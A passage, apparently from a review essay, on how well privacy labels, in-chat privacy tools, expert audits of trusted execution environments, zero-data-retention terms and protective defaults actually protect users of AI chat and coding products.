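| People rewriting their own prompts | 28 per cent of rewrites prevented the inference |
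| ChatGPT rewriting prompts | 50 per cent |
| Rescriber | 24 per cent with placeholders, 12 per cent with more general wording |

More information can therefore leave people overconfident, which is a particular danger when a company advertises a privacy feature. A useful label would include the feature's limits alongside its promise. A ZDR label, for example, could read "We don't keep your prompts, but we do keep files you upload". Nobody seems to have measured how well such a label works.

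Another approach is to teach people while they use the product. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a privacy panel inside a chatbot. Seven participants said it had made them think more about privacy or become more cautious, and one had started removing or faking private details before sending a prompt. These are self-reports given after a study about privacy, so they don't show how long the caution lasts. Malki and colleagues suggest moving deleted chats to a separate list with a date for permanent deletion. This would correct the mistake about timing when someone deletes a chat, but they haven't tested it.

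Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Rules that participants had written in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than approving each action or having a model review it. In most cases, a person had explicitly approved the unwanted action.

### Leaving the checks to experts

McCall and colleagues conclude that decisions about TEEs are best left to experts. The same argument could apply to most of the evidence about AI providers. Most people can't inspect a server's firmware, and they don't need to if someone competent does it for them. cereblab's capture of Grok Build's traffic benefited even users who never heard about it, because xAI then turned the uploads off for everyone.

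Experts can also compare products for people who don't have time to read the terms. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025) scores coding assistants on privacy, using weights set by experts. The paper recommends enterprise plans partly because they often include zero data retention, but Anthropic's version doesn't cover the chat interface for its Enterprise customers. A buyer who followed the advice without checking the terms could lack the protection they expected.

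Experts also make mistakes when building these systems. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (Niu, Shi et al., 2025) examines how developers use and misuse TEEs in real applications, and Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's Private Processing before its launch. Relying on experts is more reasonable when several can examine a system independently and publish their findings. A confidential audit report gives an individual subscriber much less to rely on.

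Even a perfect audit wouldn't tell people which settings they had chosen on their accounts. Malki and colleagues therefore recommend defaults that protect privacy, since ordinary users can't be expected to know which option is safest. If training had been off by default, the 196 people in their survey who hadn't opted out would have been protected without reading anything, and those who didn't mind training could still have turned it on.
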